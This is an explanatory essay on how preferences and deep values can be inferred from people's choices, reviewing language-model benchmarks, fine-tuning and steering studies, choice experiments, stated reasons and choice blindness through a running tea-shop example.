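| All models | 30 | 25 | 33 |

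Reasoning lowered the rate at which every model followed the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the surface features, which the written explanations often mentioned. The number of example choices made no practical difference. The models followed the value 31% of the time when given four or five and 30% of the time when given 20 or 40.

The value itself mattered more. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, while honesty and self-improvement had the lowest rates. The researchers also asked each model to rate the values from 1 to 10, and each extra point for distinctiveness went with 25% higher odds of following the value. They call this analysis exploratory, but the result makes sense if some values are easier to notice. Among descriptions of office software, an agent that respects religious customs stands out more than one that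 gives accurate information, since almost any product description includes that promise.

The models also tended to follow the value on the same questions. On average, two models gave the same answer 74% of the time. If each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, independently of the others, they would have agreed only 58% of the time.

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but this doesn't show that they are worse at recognising values. Guessing gets 50% on this benchmark, so it can raise a score that would otherwise be below 50%. If the small Llama model guessed on half the questions and answered the rest like the large one, it would follow the value 37% of the time, which is exactly its score.

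### Why 50% isn't a pass mark

The examples fit both explanations equally well. Let $v$ be the advantage in utility that the user's preferred value gives an agent, and $f$ the advantage from the preferred feature. By the logit choice rule, the log-odds of the user's choice are

$$v + f \quad \text{in the examples} \qquad\qquad v - f \quad \text{in the test}$$

where the test figure is for the option with the preferred value. Suppose the user's record implies that $v + f$ is 4:

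| From the value | From the feature | Same choice in another example | Value option in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

Choosing between these rows requires a prior however many examples there are, as it did for the teas. With the prior used there, an observer who thinks the value option more likely after five examples will still think so after forty. The flat results for longer records are therefore not evidence that the models failed to learn from the examples.

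The score also doesn't measure how confident the models were, because they had to name one option. A model that gave the feature option a slightly higher probability on every question, and always named the likelier option, would score zero.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reported an earlier test with the same design. It gave language models labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well, then tested them on cases where the rules disagreed. It described the result more neutrally, as a "feature bias", and treated neither rule as the right one. The 30% figure is good evidence of a bias towards surface features in this sense, but calling that bias a mistake requires some reason to think that real users with these records would choose according to the value.

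One could argue that the user in the legal example will choose the agent that sends regular updates. The wording about updates is almost the same in every example, while the values are harder to tell apart because avoiding harm and correcting errors both involve being careful. According to one example, regular updates may also help to prevent problems, so a user who cares about preventing harm might choose the agent that sends them.

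We could settle part of this by giving the test questions to people. If people followed the value 80% of the time, the models would look poor at understanding users, but if they followed it 30% of the time, the models would be making the same inference as everyone else. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't collect human answers. A human baseline would still show only what people infer about the users, who are invented and have no true preferences to check the inference against.

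Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, because values are subtler than surface features and don't always guide what people do. They also call the perfect confound a "worst-case" scenario, since values and features wouldn't always occur together in real records. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than the raw score.

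### When the prompt says to follow the value

The models' choices are harder to defend when the prompt explicitly says that values take priority. The test then has an intended answer, and the models chose it only a third of the time.

Language models could recognise the values when the prompt named them, scoring 95% and 99% on the same two checks that Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the human participants. The researchers concluded that the models struggle to infer which value lies behind a pattern of choices. This is plausible, but the instruction didn't say which attributes counted as values. A model could have decided that someone who always picks the agent with frequent updates has an underlying value of transparency, and so chosen option B while trying to follow the instruction.

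Two further tests would help. The first would name the user's value in the prompt and then offer the swapped options. If the model still chose by the feature, it would be failing to use the value rather than failing to identify it. The second would vary the features at random in the examples while the user always chose by the value. This would show whether the model can learn a value from choices at all.

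The benchmark also asks for a prediction, whereas the researchers are mainly concerned with agents that act for people, and the best action can differ from the most likely choice. Suppose a patient can see either a family doctor who explains nothing or a doctor from another specialty who explains things well. An assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she cares about family medicine and a 30% chance that she cares about clear explanations, so it should predict that she will choose the family doctor. But if the wrong doctor would be three times as bad for her when she cares about explanations as when she cares about family medicine, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ for the family doctor and $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ for the other doctor. The assistant should therefore book the other doctor, even though the benchmark would probably mark that answer wrong.

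### Wanting to want something

Ashkinaze and colleagues take the idea of a deep value from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires from second-order ones. A first-order desire is something a person wants, such as a blue sweet instead of a red one. A second-order desire is about the person's own desires, as when someone wants to be the kind of person who wants justice and would endorse that desire on reflection. The researchers add that deep values are more likely to become part of someone's identity, and that people who disagree about them tend to think somebody is wrong.

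The researchers tested whether other people recognise this distinction by explaining it to 28 participants, who then rated pairs of values and pairs of surface features on a scale from −2 (deep) to +2 (shallow). Values averaged −0.98 and features 0.34, so participants saw a difference but rated the features as only slightly shallow. Of the ratings that weren't at the midpoint, 70% matched the researchers' own labels. This rose to 91% when the researchers counted only the features selected for the benchmark, partly because they had used the same ratings to remove features that participants considered deep.

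Whether a desire is deep in Frankfurt's sense depends on the person who has it. One lawyer might endorse her desire for frequent updates because she thinks she has a duty to know what software does on her behalf. Another might avoid every risk of harm because he fears being sued, and wish he were less timid. The benchmark treats the desire to avoid harm as deep and the desire for updates as shallow for both lawyers.

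A user's choices between two agents wouldn't reveal which of her desires she endorses. The driver tempted by the bakery could show that she didn't endorse her taste for pastries by choosing a satnav that left out Mill Road, but the benchmark's users never get to restrict their own options. Even if we knew which desires a user endorsed, we couldn't assume that they decide her choices. People often choose against the values they most want to have, so a model that always predicted the deep value would sometimes overestimate how closely the user follows it.

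### Newer models and related tests

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. None is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The drop to 25% came from short explanations by ordinary models, so reasoning may not have the same effect on newer systems.

Other tests of personalisation include later models, but they measure different things. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether 25 models could keep track of a user's changing preferences. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right, where guessing would give 20%. When models made a mistake, they chose the answer that fitted an outdated preference 29.2% of the time, where picking evenly among the four wrong answers would give 25%. They did only 2.7 percentage points worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't,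 so most of their errors must have a cause other than the change.

In *APM* (2026), a model has to learn a user's preferences about style, such as tone, length and formality, from a conversation. These would count as shallow in the Deep Value Benchmark, but here they are what the user wants. The test links users' traits to styles arbitrarily, so a model can't succeed by relying on stereotypes. A model trained to discount style whenever a moral value was also present might score higher on the Deep Value Benchmark but serve these users worse.

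There is some evidence that language models can infer values from ordinary conversation. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared a model's estimates of people's 19 Schwartz values, based on their chats, with their survey answers. On a six-point scale, the estimates equaled the survey answers 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would be equal about 17% of the time and within one point at most half the time. The model did worse on values that had never come up in the chats. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) also found that models could generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied widely between tasks. In conversation, users can say why they want something, which gives a chatbot evidence that the Deep Value Benchmark leaves out.

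A test needs a standard for what a model should infer from the evidence it has. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares a model's flight recommendations with those of an ideal assistant, which starts with a prior over the user's preferences and updates it by Bayes' theorem. The user's preferences stay the same throughout, and after each round the model sees which flight the user prefers. A similar comparison in the Deep Value Benchmark would let us distinguish a model with an unusual prior from one that reasons badly, but someone would first have to choose a prior for how much users care about values and surface features.

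Language models might be able to supply that prior. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to guess what a particular user is likely to care about, turns the guesses into starting weights for a logit model, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as the user makes choices. This method was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than giving the language model the past choices in a prompt and having it predict the next one directly, and was never significantly less accurate. The Deep Value Benchmark uses direct prediction, so the models it tests might predict better if they only supplied the prior and a separate program did the updating. Their answers to the benchmark's questions would still depend on the prior, though.

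## Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of choice

The models in the Deep Value Benchmark had to predict someone else's choices. A company can also train a model to make choices itself by *fine-tuning* it, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot to pick cautious investments. The chatbot might learn only to pick cautious investments, or it might learn a general dislike of risk that also affects its medical advice. Either would lead to the same picks during training.

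### A hundred shoppers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 named characters. Each character chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed in five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always took the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model couldn't do well by guessing what most people like.

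The researchers then gave the models 50 new pairs of options for each character and used a logit model to estimate the weights behind their choices. The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. A model that had only memorised the condos in its training examples couldn't have done this, so both models had learned attribute weights that they could apply to new options.

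But character and category always occurred together in the training data. A model could have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, or that high ceilings count against a condo whoever is buying it. To find out which, someone would have to ask the model to choose a condo for Thor or a hotel room for Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues tested these characters only on their usual purchases. The training also gave the models little reason to generalise from one category to another. The researchers drew the weights separately for each category, so a taste in condos did not predict a taste in refrigerators.

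### Reading utilities from a network

A bank's chatbot might be more likely to generalise, since most decisions involve some risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how twelve language models weigh risk against return, then fine-tuned one of the models to weigh the two differently.

The method relies on how language models write. Before producing each token, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. At the standard setting for randomness, it then picks one by the logit choice rule, with the scores as utilities. McFadden had to infer commuters' utilities from how they travelled, but an economist can read a model's scores directly if its developer has released the model.

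Each prompt offered two annual portfolios, labelled A and B, and gave the expected return and standard deviation of each. The model had to answer with one letter. If $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in per cent, Buchanan and Foster's formula for utility is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

and the log-odds of choosing A are $\kappa(V_A - V_B)$. Here $\beta$ measures how much the model dislikes risk, and $\kappa$ measures how decisively it acts on differences in utility.

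The scores also depended on the labels. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. In the choice equation, the label has its own option constant, whatever portfolio it stands for. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by presenting each menu a second time with the portfolios swapped. They then found that all twelve models were risk averse, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011.

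### Training a model to tolerate risk

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The target $\beta$ was 0.0001 for one copy, which would make it almost indifferent to risk, and 0.0045 for the other. For each training menu, they calculated the log-odds implied by the target $\beta$ and penalised the model for deviating from them. This gave the model more information than a list of picks would, because it learned how strongly to prefer each portfolio. Other penalties discouraged it from favouring a label.

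On new menus, the two copies had a $\beta$ of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the estimates miss by about four standard errors in the first case and three and a half in the second. These misses have little practical effect. The table uses their estimates to calculate how often each version would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 12% over a safer one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%:

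| Standard deviation of the riskier portfolio | Before fine-tuning | Trained to 0.0001 | Trained to 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 40% | 43% | 99.9% | 43% |
| 50% | 35% | 99.9% | 4% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama had a $\beta$ of 0.0091, so both copies became more tolerant of risk. It also had a very low $\kappa$, which kept its choices close to random. The copy trained to 0.0045 has a $\kappa$ almost 20 times as high, so it reacts much more sharply as the risk rises, even though it is less risk-averse.

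The copies succeeded on the new menus, so they hadn't just memorised portfolios. But these menus used the same question, with the same two attributes and a one-letter answer, so the copies could have learned either a general attitude to risk or a formula for this one question. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the trained attitude would affect other kinds of decision. They point out that people's attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life.

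Llama's answers before fine-tuning give us reason to doubt that the trained attitude would carry over. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact list, the model's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, nearly as large a change as fine-tuning it to be almost indifferent to risk had produced. Llama was an extreme case. The $\beta$ of Google's Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across the same changes in wording. Buchanan and Foster tested these changes only on models they hadn't fine-tuned, so we don't know whether the trained attitudes would persist under a new wording.

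### From a single choice to a long answer

People seldom ask a chatbot for a one-letter answer. If the bank's customers ask for advice, they will get several paragraphs, and a preference measured from forced choices may not show up in them. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the two formats using moral values instead of attitudes to risk. They tested five families of small models before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

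For the short format, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset already listed which of 301 values each action supports. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure supports honesty, courage and four other values, while keeping quiet supports privacy, independence and "self".

Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to turn the choices into a rating for each value. Every value starts with a rating of 25. The values behind each action form a team, the chosen action's team wins, and the algorithm raises the winners' ratings and lowers the losers'. It assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, much as the candy model adds up the contents of a bag. In a worked example, a team of five values beats a team of two, and the winners' ratings rise only to 25.013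 because the larger team was expected to win. In the next dilemma, honesty, courage and integrity beat a team of four, and their ratings rise to about 29.5.

The ratings therefore depend on how many values the dataset lists for each action. If someone had listed two more values for the losing action, the same choice would have counted as a bigger upset. Values on the same team also share the credit. After those two dilemmas, honesty and courage have identical ratings, and only dilemmas that separate them can show which matters more to the model.

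For the long format, Nair and Wang asked each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values it considered most appropriate. GPT-4o then labelled each argument with values from the same set of 301. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared, on average, in the answers that mentioned it.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, although agreement was somewhat better after the models had learned to follow instructions. Long answers of different lengths also agreed only weakly with each other, although those with 10 and 20 arguments were more like each other than like those with 5.

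This doesn't prove that the models act on different values in the two formats. The value labels came from the dataset's lists in one format and from GPT-4o in the other, so differences in labelling would lower the correlation even if the models acted on the same values in both. Noise would lower it too, and some models, especially OLMo, ordered their arguments inconsistently when given the same prompt several times. The long format also favours a value that rarely comes up but appears first when it does.

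Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on forced choices alone to predict a model's advice. Nair and Wang didn't fine-tune their models on a narrow set of choices, so such training might still produce a preference that is more consistent across formats.

### Acting cautiously and claiming to be cautious

Plunkett and colleagues tried an easier way to find out what their shopper models had learned, which was to ask them. In new conversations without its earlier choices, each model reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute on a character's behalf. The reports correlated with the weights behind its actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. At that level, a model would get the direction of a preference right roughly two times in three. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the accuracy came from the training on choices.

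The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers don't claim that the models find the answer by introspection. Fine-tuning on choices may have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect.

These reports were about the same purchases the models had learned to make. A bank would want to know something broader, such as whether its chatbot had become cautious in general. This could mean that the chatbot avoids risk in many different tasks, which is a general trait in behaviour, or that it describes itself as cautious across many questions, which is a general trait in self-description. A model can have one trait without the other.

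Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, separated behaviour from self-description in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's internal state while it answers, instead of fine-tuning. They measured behaviour in two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which going further can win more but risks a loss. They measured self-description with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks.

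Some patterns came from descriptions of people, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure". Others came from comparing the model's internal state in situations where it would choose to take more risk with its state in situations where it would choose to take less. An effect counted only if it was far larger than the effects of random patterns.

| Source of the pattern | Changed behaviour | Changed self-description |
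|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |

The patterns made from choices had strong effects, but a pattern from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Both games involve pursuing a reward at the risk of a loss, yet the part of these models' internal state that drives risky choices seems mostly specific to each game.

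Patterns made from instructions to take risks in a particular game often changed both how a model behaved and how it described itself. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these patterns linked to surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. A model can learn to "turn over more cards" by choosing bigger numbers, without having any attitude to risk.

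Plunkett and colleagues' results with shoppers seem to contradict this, since training on choices made self-descriptions more accurate. The results may differ because Plunkett and colleagues asked about the trained choices themselves, whereas the questionnaires asked about the model's character in general. Fine-tuning may also affect self-description in ways that steering doesn't.

A bank could use the same kinds of test on a chatbot that it had fine-tuned to choose cautious portfolios. The possible results are:

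| What the chatbot learned | New portfolios | Card game | Risk questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for portfolios | More cautious | No change | No change |
| A rule for portfolios and a cautious self-description | More cautious | No change | More cautious |
| General caution in behaviour only | More cautious | More cautious | No change |
| General caution in both | More cautious | More cautious | More cautious |

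Buchanan and Foster tested their fine-tuned models only on new portfolios, where all four possibilities predict the same result. A single card game wouldn't establish general caution either, because so little carried over from one game to the other. The bank would need to use several unrelated tasks and give the questionnaire in a separate conversation so that the chatbot couldn't base its answers on choices it had just made. It could also fine-tune a second copy to take risks. If both copies then described themselves as more cautious, the change would have come from something common to both rounds of training, not from the caution in the first copy's examples.

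## Asking for reasons and designing choices that separate the readings

A bank can test its own chatbot on as many tasks as it likes, but someone observing the tea shopper has only her receipts, which could equally well reflect a preference for her usual tea or for low prices. To find out more, he can change what the shop offers her or ask her why she chose what she did.

### A week with the prices reversed

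If the shop swaps the prices, her usual tea will cost £2 more than the other. This creates a *separating choice*, one where the two readings predict different picks. On the object-specific reading, price never mattered, so she still takes her usual tea 90% of the time. On the general-value reading, the extra £2 counts against that tea, so the log-odds of her choosing it fall from 2.2 to −2.2 and she takes it only 10% of the time.

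If she takes it anyway, her choice is nine times as probable on the object-specific reading. An observer who started with even odds should now be 90% sure of that reading, and a second week with the same result would make him 99% sure. The strength of the evidence depends on the prices:

| Price of the usual tea | Takes it, object-specific reading | Takes it, general-value reading | Evidence if she takes it | Evidence if she takes the other |
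|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 less, as before | 90% | 90% | None | None |
| The same | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for the tea | 5 to 1 for price |
| £2 more | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for the tea | 9 to 1 for price |
| £4 more | 90% | 1% | 74 to 1 for the tea | 10 to 1 for price |

She may also care about both the tea and saving money. Her old receipts give $c + 2w = 2.2$, where $c$ is the constant for her usual tea and $w$ is the weight on each pound saved. Suppose that over many weeks with the prices reversed she takes her usual tea half the time. Then $c - 2w = 0$, and the only solution to both equations is $c = 1.1$ and $w = 0.55$, so the observer no longer needs a prior to work out how much each motive contributes.

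Reversing the prices only tests whether she buys her usual tea because it is cheaper. If she keeps buying it, she may be attached to that tea or she may like strong tea, and the observer would need to offer her another tea of the same strength to find out. She might also keep buying it because she takes the higher price as a sign that the blend has improved.

### Choice experiments

Shops rarely reverse their prices to help an observer. In a *choice experiment*, a researcher makes up the menus and asks people what they would pick. If each tea can cost £3 or £5, there are four menus:

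| Usual tea | Other tea | Log-odds of the usual tea |
|---|---|---|
| £3 | £3 | $c$ |
| £3 | £5 | $c + 2w$ |
| £5 | £3 | $c - 2w$ |
| £5 | £5 | $c$ |

Across these menus, her usual tea is cheaper as often as it is more expensive. The average of the four log-odds is $c$, and the gap between the two middle rows is $4w$, so the researcher can estimate $c$ and $w$ separately. The shopper's receipts cover only the second row.

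With more attributes, there are too many possible questions for anyone to answer them all. The 72 teas described earlier make 2,556 pairs. But a model that adds up attribute weights has only eight weights, which a researcher can estimate from far fewer pairs, chosen so that no attribute tends to occur with another.

This makes the choices less realistic. Someone who ticks a box for the £5 tea doesn't have to pay £5. A questionnaire also prints the price beside every option, so a shopper who never reads shelf labels may give price a lot of weight in her answers. And separating attributes that normally occur together can produce options that people find implausible. A car dealer who wants to know whether customers pay for speed or for German engineering has to ask about a fast, cheap car. If a customer turns it down because she assumes it is unreliable, the dealer will underestimate how much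 she likes speed.

A real price change in a shop avoids most of these problems, but the shop can vary only a few attributes. For example, it can't make a tea stronger and still sell the same tea.

### Asking which feature mattered

The observer could also ask the shopper why she made her choice, without changing the menu. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this with people teaching a simulated car to drive. Each person saw two short drives, chose the better one, and then said which feature was most responsible for the preference. The seven features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane.

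To learn from the second answer, the program needs a model of how people give reasons. The researchers adapted the logit choice rule. If $d_k$ is the size of the difference between the two drives in feature $k$, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight, the probability that a person names feature $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\beta w_k d_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta w_j d_j}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that the person identifies reasons more reliably. The program then updates its beliefs about the weights by Bayes' theorem.

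The same formula gives the strength of a stated reason as evidence in the tea shop. Suppose the shopper buys her usual tea at the usual low price, and the observer asks whether the tea or the price mattered more. With $\beta$ at 1, she says "price" 90% of the time on the general-value reading and 10% of the time on the object-specific one. Her answer therefore favors one reading over the other by 9 to 1, as strongly as her choice would in a week with the £2 price difference reversed. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ratio is only 3 to 1, and with $\beta$ at 0 she names reasons at random.

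In simulations with up to 40 questions, the program learned the true weights faster when it also asked about features. Ten people then trained the car twice, answering 20 questions with feature queries and 20 without. On new stretches of road, they chose the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. The same number of questions therefore produced a better car, though each question asked for more. Basu and colleagues don't report how many comparisons feature queries saved.

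Part of the gain may have come from the choice of drives. In a pilot study, people also made more reliable comparisons when the program asked about features. The researchers estimated that someone comparing two drives whose scores differed by half a point would pick the better one 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% without. They suggest this was because their method chose drives that differed in only a few features, as a well-designed choice experiment might.

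The program chose its questions by a rule that a shopkeeper should be wary of copying. For a choice between two options, the rule gives a question a score of

$$1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the chances of each answer, averaged over everything the program still thinks possible. With even odds on the two readings, the original tea prices score 0.18 and the reversed prices score 0.5. But a choice between two identical packets of tea also scores 0.5, because nobody can predict the answer, although the answer would reveal nothing. Basu and colleagues mention information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, as an alternative. On that measure, the identical packets score zero.

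### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learned from what people leave out. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, we would normally assume that weight didn't matter. So their program creates extra comparisons by swapping some or all of the unmentioned features between the mushrooms and keeping the person's choice the same. If five unmentioned features differ, one answer produces 31 extra comparisons.

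If a shopper in the tea shop says that only the price mattered, the program would use her answer to fill in the separating choice without presenting it to her. It would swap the prices of the two teas and record that she took the other tea, now the cheaper one, over her usual tea. This saves a question if her stated reason is right, but if it is wrong, the program has recorded a choice she would not have made.

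The researchers tested the method on simulated choices between mushrooms, on flights with descriptions written by real people, and with 36 participants who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. With the same number of examples, it learned more accurate rewards than a method that used only comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. Like the driving study, this one gives no single figure for how many comparisons the method saved. Participants who described their reasons did not take significantly longer or feel more frustrated than those who only made comparisons.

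But the researchers gave participants scoring rules for mushrooms and taught them to calculate the scores, so participants could read the right reason off the screen rather than report their own tastes. The study shows that a program can use accurate reasons, but not how often people who choose for themselves can provide them.

The method also assumes that a preference for an object comes from preferences for its features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without otherwise caring about bounciness, colour or size. The object-specific reading is correct for that person, but she can't say so by choosing from a list of features. An observer who asks the tea shopper for her reason should therefore let her answer "I just like that one".

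### Turning choices into written principles

Most existing records contain choices without reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to guess the reasons afterwards. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgements and produces the list:

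1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs, noting which answer the principle favours or that it doesn't apply.
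5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or often favour the wrong answer, and keeps the best of the rest.

The researchers then gave the list of principles to a language model and had it predict choices it hadn't seen. The list made almost no difference on ordinary human choices, because the model already shared most of the raters' preferences. So they reversed every choice, making the worse answer the winner. With principles drawn from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without the principles. The principles clearly helped, but reversing GPT-4o's usual judgement would have scored about 73%.

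They also wrote principles for two individuals, from 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped reproduce that person's choices but worked poorly for the other person's. With so few choices, the researchers held none back for testing, so the lists might fit the choices each person had made without predicting their next ones.

More recent results are modest. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried the method with six language models on three sets of comparisons. A language model using the principles predicted 64.5% of unseen choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting weak principles using examples where they led to wrong predictions raised this to 65.5%.

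The main difficulty is that a list of principles names attributes but not their weights. If one principle favours brevity and another favours detail, something else has to decide between them. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the language model's judgement with a majority vote of the same principles, the two methods agreed on only 73% of choices, or 78% with the rewritten principles. Language models also interpret the same principle differently. Two models applying the same principle to the same pair favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when one model repeated the task. Some of the 64.5% may therefore come from the preferences of the model that reads the list.

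### Profiles of individual people

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) divide each person's ratings into two parts. One language model reads the first part and describes the values that might explain it, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model reads only this description and predicts the ratings in the other part. They train the second model on half of the people and test it on the other half, so it has to learn to use descriptions in general.

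They measure a description's usefulness by how much it reduces the second model's prediction error, compared with knowing nothing about the person. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions gave the model more than 70% of the improvement it got from reading the original ratings. They also predicted better than demographic details in four of the five datasets that included such details. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology predict a great deal.

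Some of the information lost in the descriptions may concern particular items, which a summary of general values would leave out. A poorly written summary would also lose information, so the amount lost doesn't measure how much people's tastes depend on the particular item. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several values may fit the same ratings and the model may then pick one arbitrarily.

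A written profile can look sensible and still be useless. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a recommender that uses written profiles of its users. The program had to rank one item a user had liked against 99 the user had never tried. It scored 0.54, compared with about 0.5 for random ranking and 0.70 for a program that recommended whatever was popular. The study attributes this to the training data, which contained only ratings of items that users had chosen. A program can fit such ratings with one constant for each user and one for each item, without learning which items suit which profile.

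### Reasons people give for choices they didn't make

People's own reasons can correct a language model's guess. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". In one reply, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it names the words it can't interpret. A rater preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive. Without that explanation, an observer might conclude that the rater likes detail.

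Bell and colleagues turn such explanations into principles and combine them with people's general statements about how AI should behave. In a survey, 41 of 51 participants preferred the resulting list to one inferred from choices alone. But half of its principles came from the general statements, so the survey can't show how much the explanations contributed.

The objection to asking people for their reasons is that they may not know them. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen.

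People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said later that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Many explained a choice they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they used for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

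Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the card trick as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 article was about people's reports on their own minds. Older experiments could show that a group's stated reasons didn't match its choices, while the card trick can show that a particular person has given a false reason.

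The effect also occurs with the kind of comparison that companies use to train chatbots. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine of them missed all four swaps.

These experiments show that a confident, detailed reason can be false, but not how often reasons are false when nobody has swapped anything. The people looking at faces were explaining a judgement of attractiveness, which is hard to put into words, and the experimenter had misled them about which face they had chosen. The tea shopper would find her choice easier to explain if she had just compared two prices. In both experiments, some people who missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as praising a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

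### Checking a reason against later choices

An observer can test a stated reason by treating it as a prediction, and one choice that separates the readings can outweigh a fairly reliable reason. Suppose the shopper says that she buys on price, and people in her position name the right reason 70% of the time. If the observer started at even odds, he should now be 70% sure of the general-value reading. If she then pays £2 more for her usual tea, his confidence should fall to about 21%.

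The check must use choices where the possible reasons predict different answers. Findeis et al. and Bell et al. both score principles by how well they predict recorded choices. If the friendlier answer in a dataset is nearly always the longer one, "prefer friendly answers" and "prefer long answers" will get almost the same score, whether the principles came from a person or a language model.

If the shopper has said that she buys on price and knows that the observer is watching, she may take the cheaper tea to avoid looking inconsistent. The observer would do better to test her reason on purchases she has already made but he hasn't yet looked at, provided that some of them were at other prices.

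### Acting before the question is settled

A shopping assistant has to act before it has ruled out every explanation but one. It can keep both readings, assign a probability to each, and work out what it should do under each.

Often the assistant should do the same thing on either reading. If the usual tea is still the cheaper one, it should buy that tea, and asking would waste the shopper's time. The readings can even lead to different predictions without requiring different actions, as with the biscuits. On the object-specific reading, the assistant has no reason to prefer either packet, so as far as it can tell, it loses nothing by buying the cheaper one.

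The readings do conflict when her usual tea becomes the more expensive one. Suppose getting the wrong tea would be as bad for her as losing £2, and answering a question as bad as losing 10p. If the readings are equally likely, the expected loss from guessing is £1, so the assistant should ask. If her answer leaves it 90% sure, the expected loss from guessing the next time is still 20p, so it should ask again. After two answers that agree, the expected loss falls to about 2p, and it can order without asking. If it were buying her a car and a mistake would cost £5,000, the same confidence would leave an expected loss of about £60, so it should still ask.

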